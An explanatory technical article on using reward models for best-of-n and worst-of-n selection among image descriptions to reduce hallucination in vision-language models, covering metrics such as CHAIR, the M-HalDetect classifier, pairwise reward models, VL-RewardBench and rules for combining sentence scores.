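# Best-of-n and worst-of-n sampling with a reward model to reduce hallucination

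## Hallucination, reward models and choosing among samples

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting more accurate text from a language model without changing it. A program requests n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the best score. Researchers use worst-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the worst score, to see how bad the outputs can get and whether the scores track real differences in quality. Both methods have been used on models that describe images, which often mention things that the image does not contain.

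### Vision-language models and their errors

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a projector maps these into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and all the tokens before it.

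The dependence on earlier tokens is one source of error, because the words already generated can make a further word likely whether or not the image supports it. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a system that captioned a photograph "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A classifier given only the image did not have "fork" among its top predictions, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked it first.

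A hallucination is a statement in the response that the input does not support. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks such errors token by token, separates false objects, false attributes and false relations (and, as a fourth type, a wrong description of the whole scene). Suppose a photograph shows a man in a blue jacket next to a bicycle and a dog sitting under a bench, with a car and a traffic light in the background. A model might write:

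> A man in a **red** jacket stands next to a bicycle. A dog sits **on** the bench, and a **cup** stands beside it. The scene suggests a relaxed afternoon.

"Red" is a false attribute, "on" is a false relation and "cup" is a false object. The *HalLoc* rules don't count "beside it" as another error, because they exclude the attributes and relations of an object that does not exist. The last sentence is an interpretation, which is harder to call true or false. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) provides human labels for image descriptions in its M-HalDetect dataset. It puts interpretations in a separate category, "analysis".

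### One prompt, many responses

At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same response each time and a selector has nothing to choose from. Getting n different responses requires random sampling.

Temperature controls how random the draws are. If the model gives token v a raw score u(v), the probability of v at temperature T is exp(u(v)/T) divided by the sum of exp(u(w)/T) over all tokens w. For example, the candidates for the word after "A dog sits on the" might be "bench" with a raw score of 2, "grass" with 1 and "roof" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and under 2%. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

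*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows that when text is sampled from the full distribution, tens of thousands of improbable tokens together hold enough probability to derail a long text. Its remedy, nucleus (or top-p) sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "bench" and "grass" together reach 91%, so the method drops "roof" and the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

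A low temperature tends to give a better single response, and a higher one gives more variety. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that their summarization models did best at temperature 0 when writing one summary, but they sampled at 0.7 for best-of-n. A fair test of best-of-n therefore compares the selected response with the greedy one. Comparing it with an average random sample would exaggerate the method's benefit, because that sample may well be worse than what the model produces by default.

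### Scoring and selecting

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single score. The training data are usually human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. The model of those comparisons is

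P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores 2 points higher, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no fixed meaning.

People's preferences can conflict with accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues give a hard case, picked to show this conflict, in which four of seven labellers preferred a summary containing an inaccuracy to one that was entirely accurate but missed the point of the post. A reward model for hallucination therefore needs a narrower target than general preference. Its score should estimate how free a response is from false statements.

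Given such a model, best-of-n draws y₁, …, yₙ from the generator (the model whose responses are up for selection) and returns the yᵢ with the best r(x, yᵢ). Worst-of-n returns the one with the worst. An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks the truly best candidate, and it marks the limit of what selection can achieve. An invented case with n = 4, in which a higher score is better:

| Response | Share of false words | Reward-model score | Who picks it |
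|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.55 | |
| B | 5% | 0.80 | best-of-4 |
| C | 0% | 0.75 | oracle |
| D | 40% | 0.10 | worst-of-4 |

The average response is 16% false, and best-of-4 reduces this to 5%. The remaining gap to C is due to the reward model's error. If all four responses had contained a false statement, the oracle would also have returned a response with one, and only a better generator or more samples could have helped.

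Best-of-n became established in work on human feedback at OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, a more compute-intensive procedure that uses the reward model's scores to train the generator further. They also used it, with n up to 2,048, to study how far one can optimize for a reward model's score before the summaries get worse. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web, with n set to 4, 16 or 64. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time, and preferred its answers after reinforcement learning to the ordinary ones 58% of the time. Gunjal and colleagues applied the method to image descriptions in work first posted in 2023. It is now a standard way to use computation at inference, when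 the model is answering. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat it as one of three main extensions of learning from human feedback, and note that it needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Nakano and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues both call best-of-n "rejection sampling" because it rejects every response but one. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, this can differ from what statisticians mean by the term. In statistics, rejection sampling produces samples from a target distribution q when one can only draw from another distribution p. One picks a constant M large enough that q(y) never exceeds M·p(y), draws y from p, and accepts it with probability q(y)/(M·p(y)), drawing again after each rejection. The accepted samples follow q exactly, a classical result that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality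 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

If a generator writes an error-free caption half the time and the target is three-quarters, statistical rejection sampling with M = 1.5 accepts every error-free caption and one in three of the others, so 75% of the accepted captions are error-free. Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer fails only when all four draws contain an error, so it returns an error-free caption 94% of the time. This rate depends on n and the generator, not on a chosen target. Best-of-n always returns a candidate, however poor, and uses only the order of the scores. In the literature on hallucination, "rejection sampling" nearly always means best-of-n.

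### Measuring hallucination

Human annotation is the most direct measure of hallucination. Gunjal and colleagues had people mark spans of each description as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, and defined the hallucination rate as inaccurate words divided by all words outside the analysis spans. The invented caption above has 23 words, excluding its last sentence, which is analysis. An annotator who marks "red jacket", "on the bench" and "a cup stands beside it" as inaccurate has marked 10 of them, a rate of 43%. One who marks only the three wrong words gets 13%. Because the rate depends on where annotators draw the boundaries, it is safest to compare rates that come from the same instructions. If analysis words counted in the denominator, a model could lower its rate by adding more analysis. Including the six words about the relaxed afternoon, for example, would reduce 43% to 34%.

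The most common automatic measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects known to be in the image, and comes in two forms:

- CHAIRi is the number of false object mentions divided by all object mentions.
- CHAIRs is the number of captions with at least one false object divided by all captions.

The invented caption mentions a person, a bicycle, a dog, a bench and a cup, and one of the five is false. If three more captions mention 3, 2 and 2 objects, with one false object in the first and none in the others, CHAIRi is 2/12, or 17%, and CHAIRs is 2/4, or 50%.

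CHAIR is easy to run and repeatable, but it measures only object errors. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to the 80 object types labelled in the COCO image collection, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. The red jacket and the dog's position in the example therefore do not affect the score. Attribute and relation errors are harder to check automatically, and *GLSim* (2025), which presents a method for detecting hallucinated objects, gives the lack of comprehensive benchmarks for these errors as its reason for concentrating on objects. Word matching also introduces mistakes. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main analysis because CHAIR kept treating the colour as a fruit.

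CHAIRs rises sharply with caption length. The original definition counts sentences, which was little different from counting captions when each caption was one sentence long. Recent work, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), prompts models for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens and counts whole captions. If each mention had an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with three mentions would contain an error 27% of the time, and one with eight mentions 57% of the time. Rohrbach and colleagues found rates of 7% to 18% for the captioning systems of 2018, while Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) report 53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*. LLaVA-1.5-7B is much more capable than those systems but writes much longer descriptions, which probably explains much of the difference.

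### Why a low rate is not enough

A model that outputs nothing never hallucinates, as Gunjal and colleagues observe. Researchers therefore also report coverage, or object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the response mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), for example, includes it alongside CHAIR. The photograph in the example contains six objects from the COCO list and the caption names four of them, so its coverage is 67%. The caption "A man." would score a perfect zero on every measure of hallucination, but its coverage would be only 17%.

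Nakano and colleagues tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. A step that trimmed long answers accidentally left 74 of them empty, and those counted as truthful.

The same pattern appears in image description. Jeong and colleagues tested several methods that intervene while the model is writing. One of them, OPERA, cut CHAIRs for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 31.6% to 20.2%, but the F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the object mentions with their coverage, fell from 70.8 to 63.8. Since the mentions had become more accurate, the captions must have left out more of the objects in the images. On a second benchmark, AMBER, however, OPERA raised coverage.

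Selection among samples can have the same problem, because false objects tend to appear late in a description. Chen and colleagues tried to detect them in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions using only a word's position, without the image. Given one false and one real object at random, this method ranked the false one as more suspect about 83% of the time, matching the best of the seven detectors they tested. A reward model that had learned only to favour short descriptions would therefore probably still lower CHAIRs, and detecting this would require a coverage figure.

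## Training a reward model to spot hallucinated sentences

What a reward model learns depends on its training examples and how they are labeled. Gunjal and colleagues wanted a reward model to detect false objects, attributes and relations, so they had people mark the errors in thousands of image descriptions and trained a classifier to label each sentence. Their models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but the paper is a useful example because it documents each step from annotation to score.

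### The M-HalDetect annotations

M-HalDetect contains 16,000 descriptions, four for each of 4,000 photographs. The photographs come from COCO's validation set, because a model trained on the training set might repeat captions it had seen there. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, wrote the descriptions in answer to prompts such as "Describe the following image." At first the researchers used only prompts from InstructBLIP's training, but the responses varied too little, so they added prompts of their own. They generated the responses using nucleus sampling at temperature 1. They set aside 800 photographs and their 3,200 descriptions for testing.

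Ten annotators labelled the text, after each had passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. They divided the text into spans, often shorter than a sentence, and marked each as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. They counted implausible analysis as inaccurate and used a fourth label, unsure, as a last resort for spans they could not classify.

Unmarked words counted as accurate, so annotators could skip stock phrases such as "The image features". However, any errors they overlooked also counted as accurate.

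### From spans to sentence labels

A reward model has to work on new responses, which arrive without any marks. Sentences are convenient units because standard software can find where they end. Gunjal and colleagues converted the span labels into sentence labels with a strict rule: one inaccurate or unsure span makes the whole sentence inaccurate. They then tried two sets of labels. The binary set counts analysis as accurate, while the ternary set keeps it separate. The invented caption about the man and the dog would come out as follows:

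| Sentence | Spans marked | Binary label | Ternary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a red jacket stands next to a bicycle. | "red jacket": inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| A dog sits on the bench, and a cup stands beside it. | "on the bench", "a cup stands beside it": inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| The scene suggests a relaxed afternoon. | whole sentence: analysis | accurate | analysis |

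The conversion adds noise. Nine of the eleven words in the first sentence are outside the marked span, yet the sentence gets the same label as one that is entirely false. The label doesn't identify the jacket as the error, so the model needs many examples to learn which part of such a sentence is wrong. The rule for unsure spans adds a different kind of noise, since some of that text is presumably true.

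Gunjal and colleagues accept this because few sentences are only partly inaccurate. However, their appendix shows that sentences with an error tend to be either wholly inaccurate or inaccurate in only a few words. The rule describes sentences in the second group poorly.

### The classifier

The reward model starts as a copy of InstructBLIP, which adds to the usual design a module called the Q-Former that relates the image features to the instruction before they reach the language model, Vicuna. Gunjal and colleagues replaced Vicuna's output layer with a small layer, or head, that gives one score to each label. They trained the head and the rest of Vicuna but left the image encoder and the Q-Former unchanged. The reward model therefore has the same image encoder as the generator, and may miss some of the same details in an image.

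Vicuna's internal state at the last token of a sentence can draw on the whole sentence and everything before it, so the researchers placed the label there. If sentence k ends at token t and h(t) is the internal state at that point, the probabilities of the labels are

pₖ = softmax(W·h(t)),

where W holds the weights of the new head, and softmax turns scores into probabilities in the same way as sampling at temperature 1. The training loss for the sentence is the cross-entropy, −log pₖ(cₖ), where cₖ is the correct label. For example, if a sentence is inaccurate and the model gives that label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. If the model gives it only 20%, the loss is 1.61. All other tokens contribute nothing.

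The reward model scores every sentence in one forward pass, a single run over the finished text. This is much faster than writing the response, which takes one step per token. A sentence's score can depend on earlier sentences but not on later ones. The score of the whole response is an average of its sentence scores.

### Accuracy and its limits

On the test descriptions, the classifiers chose the correct label this often:

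| Labels | Sentence level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Binary (accurate, inaccurate) | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Ternary (accurate, inaccurate, analysis) | 71.4% | 77.2% |

The F1 scores, which usually drop when a model neglects one of the labels, were within a point of these figures. The ternary model scores lower only because its task is harder. When Gunjal and colleagues merged its "accurate" and "analysis" answers, it did about as well as the binary model. They used the ternary model for selection because the binary one tended to overrate analysis.

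At 79% accuracy per sentence, the reward model will misjudge many sentences in a long description. If its errors were independent, it would judge every sentence of a five-sentence response correctly only 31% of the time. Best-of-n can tolerate some of these errors because it needs only a rough ranking of the candidates.

The segment-level model learned from the annotators' original spans, with the label on the last token of each span. Its labels are cleaner because a wrong colour no longer causes the true words around it to be labelled false. In the test, however, the model also received the annotators' span boundaries. These may have helped it directly, since a span that ends mid-sentence suggests that the label changes there. A new response has no marked boundaries, so this model could not score candidates for best-of-n, and Gunjal and colleagues describe its accuracy as an upper bound.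 They propose training a second model to find the spans.

A simpler solution is to cut the text at fixed delimiters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this without human labels in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*. They had a vision-language model describe images under both normal conditions and conditions that provoke errors, such as a noisy image, and then asked the same model whether each phrase fitted the clean image. They used these judgments to train a small scorer based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. On M-HalDetect the scorer reached 72.0%, compared with 68.9% for the version of CLIP it started from. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 79.2%, because the units of text differ.

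Gunjal and colleagues report in their appendix how much of the model needs training. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when they trained only the new head, so the last layer of an unmodified InstructBLIP does not encode the relevant information in a form that a simple head can use. (Intermediate layers may work better. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) got good results in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* by reading an intermediate layer of a frozen model.) Training one layer of Vicuna along with the head reached 78.4% on the binary task, less than a point below the full version. Training the Q-Former instead matched the full version on the binary task, but on the ternary task its F1 score was only 62.7%, against an accuracy of 68.8%. That gap probably means the model rarely used one of the three labels.

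More annotations of the same kind would probably have helped little. Accuracy was 73.8% with a quarter of the training data, 74.7% with half and 74.9% with all of it. These figures are for a model with only the last three layers of Vicuna trained. The 74.9% matches neither of the results that the appendix gives elsewhere for that model (78.5% binary, 70.4% ternary), so the trend is more informative than the exact accuracies.

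Disagreement about the labels is more likely to limit the classifier's accuracy. Two of the paper's authors independently annotated the same 10 images and differed mainly on whether to label text as accurate or as analysis, and whether to label it as accurate or inaccurate. Labeling whole sentences removes disputes over how much of a false phrase to mark, because any marked error makes the sentence inaccurate. It does not help when people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Gunjal and colleagues expect a classifier's accuracy to level off at about the rate at which people agree, but ten images are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

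### Learning from pairs of responses

The more usual kind of reward model learns from comparisons and gives each response a single score r(x, y). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, set out the standard training for multimodal models, which minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, after the statisticians who published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952. The σ term is the preference probability given earlier, so a lower loss means a better prediction of people's choices.

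If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss is also steeper for mistakes, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. A pair in the wrong order by 2 points has about seven times as much influence on the next update as one in the right order by 2 points.

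The loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it does not determine their absolute level. Suppose we add 5 to the score of every response about a street photograph and subtract 3 from every score for a kitchen photograph. The differences between scores for the same photograph stay the same, so the loss does too. In general, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the data equally well for any function c of the prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues write that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, sets of candidates or versions of the model.

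This shift does not affect best-of-n, because all candidates answer the same prompt and the shift cancels. It does matter when deciding whether the winner is good enough to show to a user, because a high pairwise score may belong to the least bad of several poor descriptions. The sentence classifier estimates the probability that a statement is false, which has the same meaning for every image. Its estimates may still be poorly calibrated, since a model can be right 79% of the time and be far too confident.

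Developers can try to set the zero point of a reward model's scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pushes the average score of each pair towards zero. Accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty's weight, so they left it out.

The two kinds of training also teach different things. Two descriptions of five sentences each give a classifier ten labels, which show roughly where the errors are. The same text gives a pairwise model one label, which records the description people preferred. The model has to infer the reason from many such pairs, and it could be accuracy, length, style or completeness. However, the classifier's labels don't show what a description leaves out, so the classifier doesn't learn to penalize a description as incomplete as "A man." A pairwise model can learn to do so if people prefer fuller descriptions.

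Developers train a pairwise reward model to detect hallucination by choosing pairs of responses that differ mainly in accuracy. Three public datasets do this in different ways. POVID creates the rejected responses by inserting errors into accurate descriptions, RLHF-V relies on human preferences, and RLAIF-V uses other models to check the responses piece by piece.

### A test for scorers

These three datasets supplied the hallucination pairs for *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of reward models. It has 1,250 pairs, including 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general requests. A reward model passes on a pair if it ranks the better response first, so guessing gives 50%.

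To make the test hard, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small vision-language models judge each hallucination and general pair three times, with the two responses in random order. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong by majority vote. Annotators then discarded pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, including those that differed only in style, leaving 932. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators agreed substantially, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The preferred responses are not systematically longer or shorter than the rejected ones, so a scorer that favours short descriptions should gain no advantage.

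The low scores of 2024 partly reflect this selection. Qwen2-VL-7B got only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, but it was one of the four models that had filtered them, so a low score was almost inevitable. The larger Qwen2-VL-72B got 32.8%, GPT-4o 67.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 72.5%. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, the Gemini models scored above 95%. The benchmark therefore ranks scorers by their performance on difficult pairs and underestimates their accuracy on ordinary ones.

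A judge's measured accuracy also depends on whether it sees responses together or separately. Li, Wei and colleagues showed the general-purpose models both responses together. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a test in which each judge scored one response at a time. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 79.9%, compared with the published 65.4%, and Llama-3.2-11B's rose from about 38% to 76.6%. The researchers who ran this test declined to present these as benchmark results, because readers would have compared them with the public leaderboard.

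Separate scoring also helped when Li, Wei and colleagues tested two critics, both versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model further trained to judge responses. The critic that scored responses one at a time beat the one that compared them by 9.1 points on hallucination, though the comparing critic was better on reasoning. The hallucination result is encouraging for best-of-n, which is simplest when each candidate gets its own score.

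A judge's accuracy on the benchmark can predict how well it selects answers. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images from many academic subjects. The judges' benchmark accuracy correlated with the improvement they produced (r = 0.95 for one generator and 0.91 for the other). With GPT-4o as the judge, one generator's score rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. The result may not carry over to open-ended descriptions, because these questions have definite answers.

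### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Later reward models follow two main designs. Scalar models, like the one of 2023, read a response and output a number. Generative models write out an assessment first, usually of two responses side by side, and then name the better one. Their reported accuracy on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench varies widely:

| Reward model | Design | Hallucination pairs ranked correctly |
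|---|---|---|
| VL-MDR (2026) | scalar, built from several scores | 75.2% |
| Skywork-VL Reward (2025) | scalar | 79.8% |
| R1-Reward (2025) | generative | 85.7% |
| BaseReward (2025) | scalar | 92.2% |
| Proxy-GRM (2026) | generative | 93.1% |

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for VL-MDR and Skywork-VL. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report the figures for R1-Reward and BaseReward, and *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports the figure for Proxy-GRM.

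BaseReward has an architecture close to the 2023 recipe but a very different scale. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is trained on 2.8 million pairs, many of them text only. Its head has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. In a smaller experiment, this head reached 79.7% accuracy on hallucination pairs, compared with 67.4% for a single linear layer. Three layers gave 67.2% and five gave 73.2%. This erratic pattern suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

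VL-MDR is designed to make a scalar score easier to interpret. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained it on 321,000 pairs of responses with labels for 21 aspects of quality, such as object location and counting. For each prompt, the model picks the three most relevant aspects, scores the response on each and combines them into a weighted average. Its loss is max(0, 0.3 − d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's, so a pair stops influencing training once d reaches 0.3. The combined score lies between 0 and 1, but it is learned from comparisons, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that a response is 80% likely to be accurate. In a test on equal data, this design ranked 70.8% of all the benchmark's pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% for a single score.

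Generative models take more compute to run. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured 0.22 GPU-hours for VL-MDR to process the whole benchmark, and between 0.40 and 0.52 for three generative models. This difference matters more with best-of-n, because every extra candidate must be judged. A generative model that only compares pairs needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, and it has to write text for each comparison.

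The choice of training pairs seems to matter more than the reward model's design. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of scalar model on one dataset at a time. The model trained on RLAIF-V's 83,000 pairs ranked 92.4% of the hallucination pairs correctly, compared with 78.4% for the one trained on a broader mixture of 200,000 pairs. The mixture did better on reasoning pairs, with 68.6% against 55.4% for RLAIF-V. Models trained on each of four text-only datasets ranked 58% to 63% of the hallucination pairs correctly, not far above guessing.

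Part of RLAIF-V's advantage may be an artefact, because some of the test pairs come from that dataset. A model trained on the full dataset may have seen some of those pairs, and has certainly seen pairs made in the same way. This doesn't guarantee a high score, however. VL-MDR's training data drew on both RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, but VL-MDR still ranked a quarter of the hallucination pairs wrongly.

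## Scoring each response and taking the best or the worst

A sentence classifier produces several probabilities for each response, but best-of-n needs a single number to rank by. The choice of rule for combining the probabilities can change which response ranks first, even with the same classifier.

### The procedure

Gunjal and colleagues used the following steps, with n set to 16 or 64:

1. Sample n responses to the same image and prompt from the generator.
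2. Split each response into sentences, using a standard software library (the Natural Language Toolkit).
3. Run the reward model over each response to get the probability that each sentence contains no hallucination.
4. Combine these probabilities into one score for the response.
5. Return the response with the best score (best-of-n) or the worst score (worst-of-n).

The rule for step 4 is

score(y) = −(1/m) Σ log pᵢ,

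where m is the number of sentences in response y and pᵢ is the probability that sentence i contains no hallucination. Each term works like the classifier's training loss: it is 0 for a sentence that is certain to be free of hallucination and grows as the probability falls. A lower score is therefore better, and a perfect score is 0.

One figure caption in the paper instead gives the rule as the "average negative log-probability per sentence of a hallucination". Taken literally, this would reverse the ranking, because a sentence that was almost certainly false would score close to 0. The caption is probably a mistake, since the main text and the results table both refer to the probability of no hallucination, and human judges generally found the responses with lower scores more accurate.

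### A worked example

Suppose the generator writes four descriptions of a photograph, and the reward model gives their sentences these invented probabilities:

| Response | Probability of no hallucination, by sentence | Mean of −log p (2023 rule) | Sum of −log p | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80, 0.75, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
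| C | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.85 in each of eight sentences | 0.16 | 1.30 | 0.85 |

Under the 2023 rule, best-of-4 returns C and worst-of-4 returns A. Three of A's sentences are probably fine, but the fourth is probably false and accounts for most of A's score. C wins with only two sentences because the rule doesn't measure how much of the photograph a response describes.

Summing the terms instead of averaging them swaps the ranks of B and D. The sum corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the chance that the whole response is free of hallucination if the errors are independent. That chance is 34% for B and 27% for D. D has more sentences that could be wrong, but each one is more reliable than any sentence in B. B is better for a user who cannot tolerate any error, and D is better for one who wants a detailed and mostly accurate description.

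### What each rule favours

With a sum, every added sentence makes the score worse unless it is certain to be correct, so short responses have an advantage. An average removes this penalty, but padding a response with safe sentences can improve its score. If A continued with four sentences, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, its average would improve from 0.47 to 0.24, which is better than B's 0.27, even though the probable falsehood is still there. Its sum would get slightly worse.

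The logarithm makes the score sensitive to a single bad sentence. A plain average of the probabilities would put A at 0.74 and B at 0.76, whereas the 2023 rule separates them clearly. But one overconfident mistake by the classifier can also give a good response a bad score. If the classifier gave a true sentence a probability of 0.001, that sentence would add 0.86 to the average of an eight-sentence response, more than A's entire score.

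In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same rule to choose among eight solutions to problems that involve images. They rank the solutions by the geometric mean of their step scores, which gives the same order as the 2023 rule because the geometric mean of the probabilities is exp(−score). They also add a small constant before taking each logarithm, which limits how much one step can lower the mean.

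Taking the lowest probability scores a response by its worst sentence and ignores how many other errors there are. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares this rule with the product, the mean and the maximum for selecting solutions to maths problems. The maximum did poorly, as one would expect, since one good step does not make up for an error elsewhere (in the example above, A would tie for first place). The mean and the minimum both did well, with the mean slightly ahead. The paper still adopts the minimum, because one error invalidates a proof. That argument is weaker for image descriptions, where a wrong jacket colour doesn't make the sentence about the bicycle false.

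The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that the product and the minimum are suitable when each score is the probability that a step is correct. Some reward models instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. For those, the last score works better because it takes the earlier steps into account. The 2023 classifier judges each sentence separately, so its last score would reveal little about the rest of the description.

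It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean on fixed pools of 32 solutions to mathematics problems. With one reward model from the Qwen family, the two rules picked different solutions to 121 of 500 problems on one benchmark and 216 of 500 on another. Yet they produced almost the same number of correct answers, 447 each on the first benchmark and 372 against 369 on the second. Many different solutions reach the same correct answer, so a different pick often doesn't change accuracy. A description has no such final answer, and two rules that pick different descriptions will usually give the user different statements.

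Zheng also tested the effect of missing steps by deleting one step from a solution and putting the shortened version into the pool in place of another candidate. Across 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark, this changed the product's pick more often than the geometric mean's, by 9.6 percentage points on average, but by only one or two points for the Qwen model. When the replaced candidate had not been either rule's original pick, every change was a switch to the shortened solution. This is expected because the product favors solutions with fewer steps, and it is a reason to prefer an average when completeness matters.

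### The bias towards analysis

Padding can raise an average score, and the binary reward model of 2023 especially rewarded one kind of padding. Gunjal and colleagues found that it gave low scores to hallucinations but very high scores to analysis, such as "The scene suggests a relaxed afternoon." They attribute this to harmless analysis being easier to recognize than a correct factual description. To confirm that a jacket is blue, the model has to find the jacket in the image and check its colour, but it can often recognize a remark about the mood from the wording alone.

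Selection favoured responses with more subjective comment and less description, probably in part because the binary training labels count analysis as accurate. These responses could score very well without being any more accurate about the image.

Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the ternary model, and report that the problem was smaller. The main text of the paper does not define "no hallucination" for three classes, however, and the definition matters. Suppose the model gives the remark about the afternoon a 90% probability of being analysis, 8% of being accurate and 2% of being inaccurate. There are at least three ways to score it:

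- Counting both analysis and accurate text as free of hallucination gives p = 0.98. The remark costs almost nothing, and the bias remains.
- Counting only accurate text gives p = 0.08. The remark then costs 2.53, more than the 1.61 for the probable falsehood in response A.
- Leaving analysis sentences out of the average means that only the factual sentences affect the score.

The last option is closest to how the human annotators measured hallucination, because their rate also excludes analysis. It needs a separate rule for responses that contain only analysis.

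### What worst-of-n is for

Worst-of-n does not reduce hallucination, and no developer would want to show its pick to a user. Its value is in evaluation and training.

One use of best-of-n and worst-of-n sampling is to measure how much a generator's responses vary in accuracy. An average hallucination rate of 20% could mean that every description is about one-fifth false, or that most are accurate and a few are very bad. Gunjal and colleagues used worst-of-n partly to study this spread. Human judges rated 53% of the content in InstructBLIP's worst-of-64 descriptions as truthful, compared with 87% in its best-of-64.

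A worst-of-n figure describes rare responses. The chance that worst-of-n returns one of the lowest-ranked 5% of a generator's responses is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64, while a user who asks once gets such a response only 5% of the time. But the reward model makes mistakes, so the response it ranks last may not be the least accurate in the pool. An oracle that always found the least accurate one would give an even lower figure.

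Worst-of-n also tests the reward model. If the scores were random, the best and worst picks would be equally accurate on average, so a large difference in accuracy is evidence that the scores are related to accuracy. The accuracy judgments have to come from humans or another independent measure, because the scores of the two picks will differ even if the reward model is useless. Comparing best-of-n with worst-of-n isolates the effect of the reward model better than comparing best-of-n with greedy decoding, because both picks come from the same pool of responses, sampled at the same temperature.

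A large difference between worst-of-n and best-of-n does not guarantee that best-of-n works well. For example, a pool of eight descriptions might contain one that is 60% false and seven that range from 5% to 25%. If a reward model always ranked the worst one last but ordered the other seven at random, worst-of-8 would be 60% false and best-of-8 about 15% false, but a random description would be only about 21% false. Most of the difference comes from the bottom of the ranking, while best-of-n depends on the top, so a comparison with the greedy response is still necessary.

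### Worst responses as training examples

The worst response can also serve as a negative example. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train a generator on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They often make these pairs by sampling several responses, scoring them with a reward model, and using the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. This can reduce hallucination, but only by changing the generator through training.

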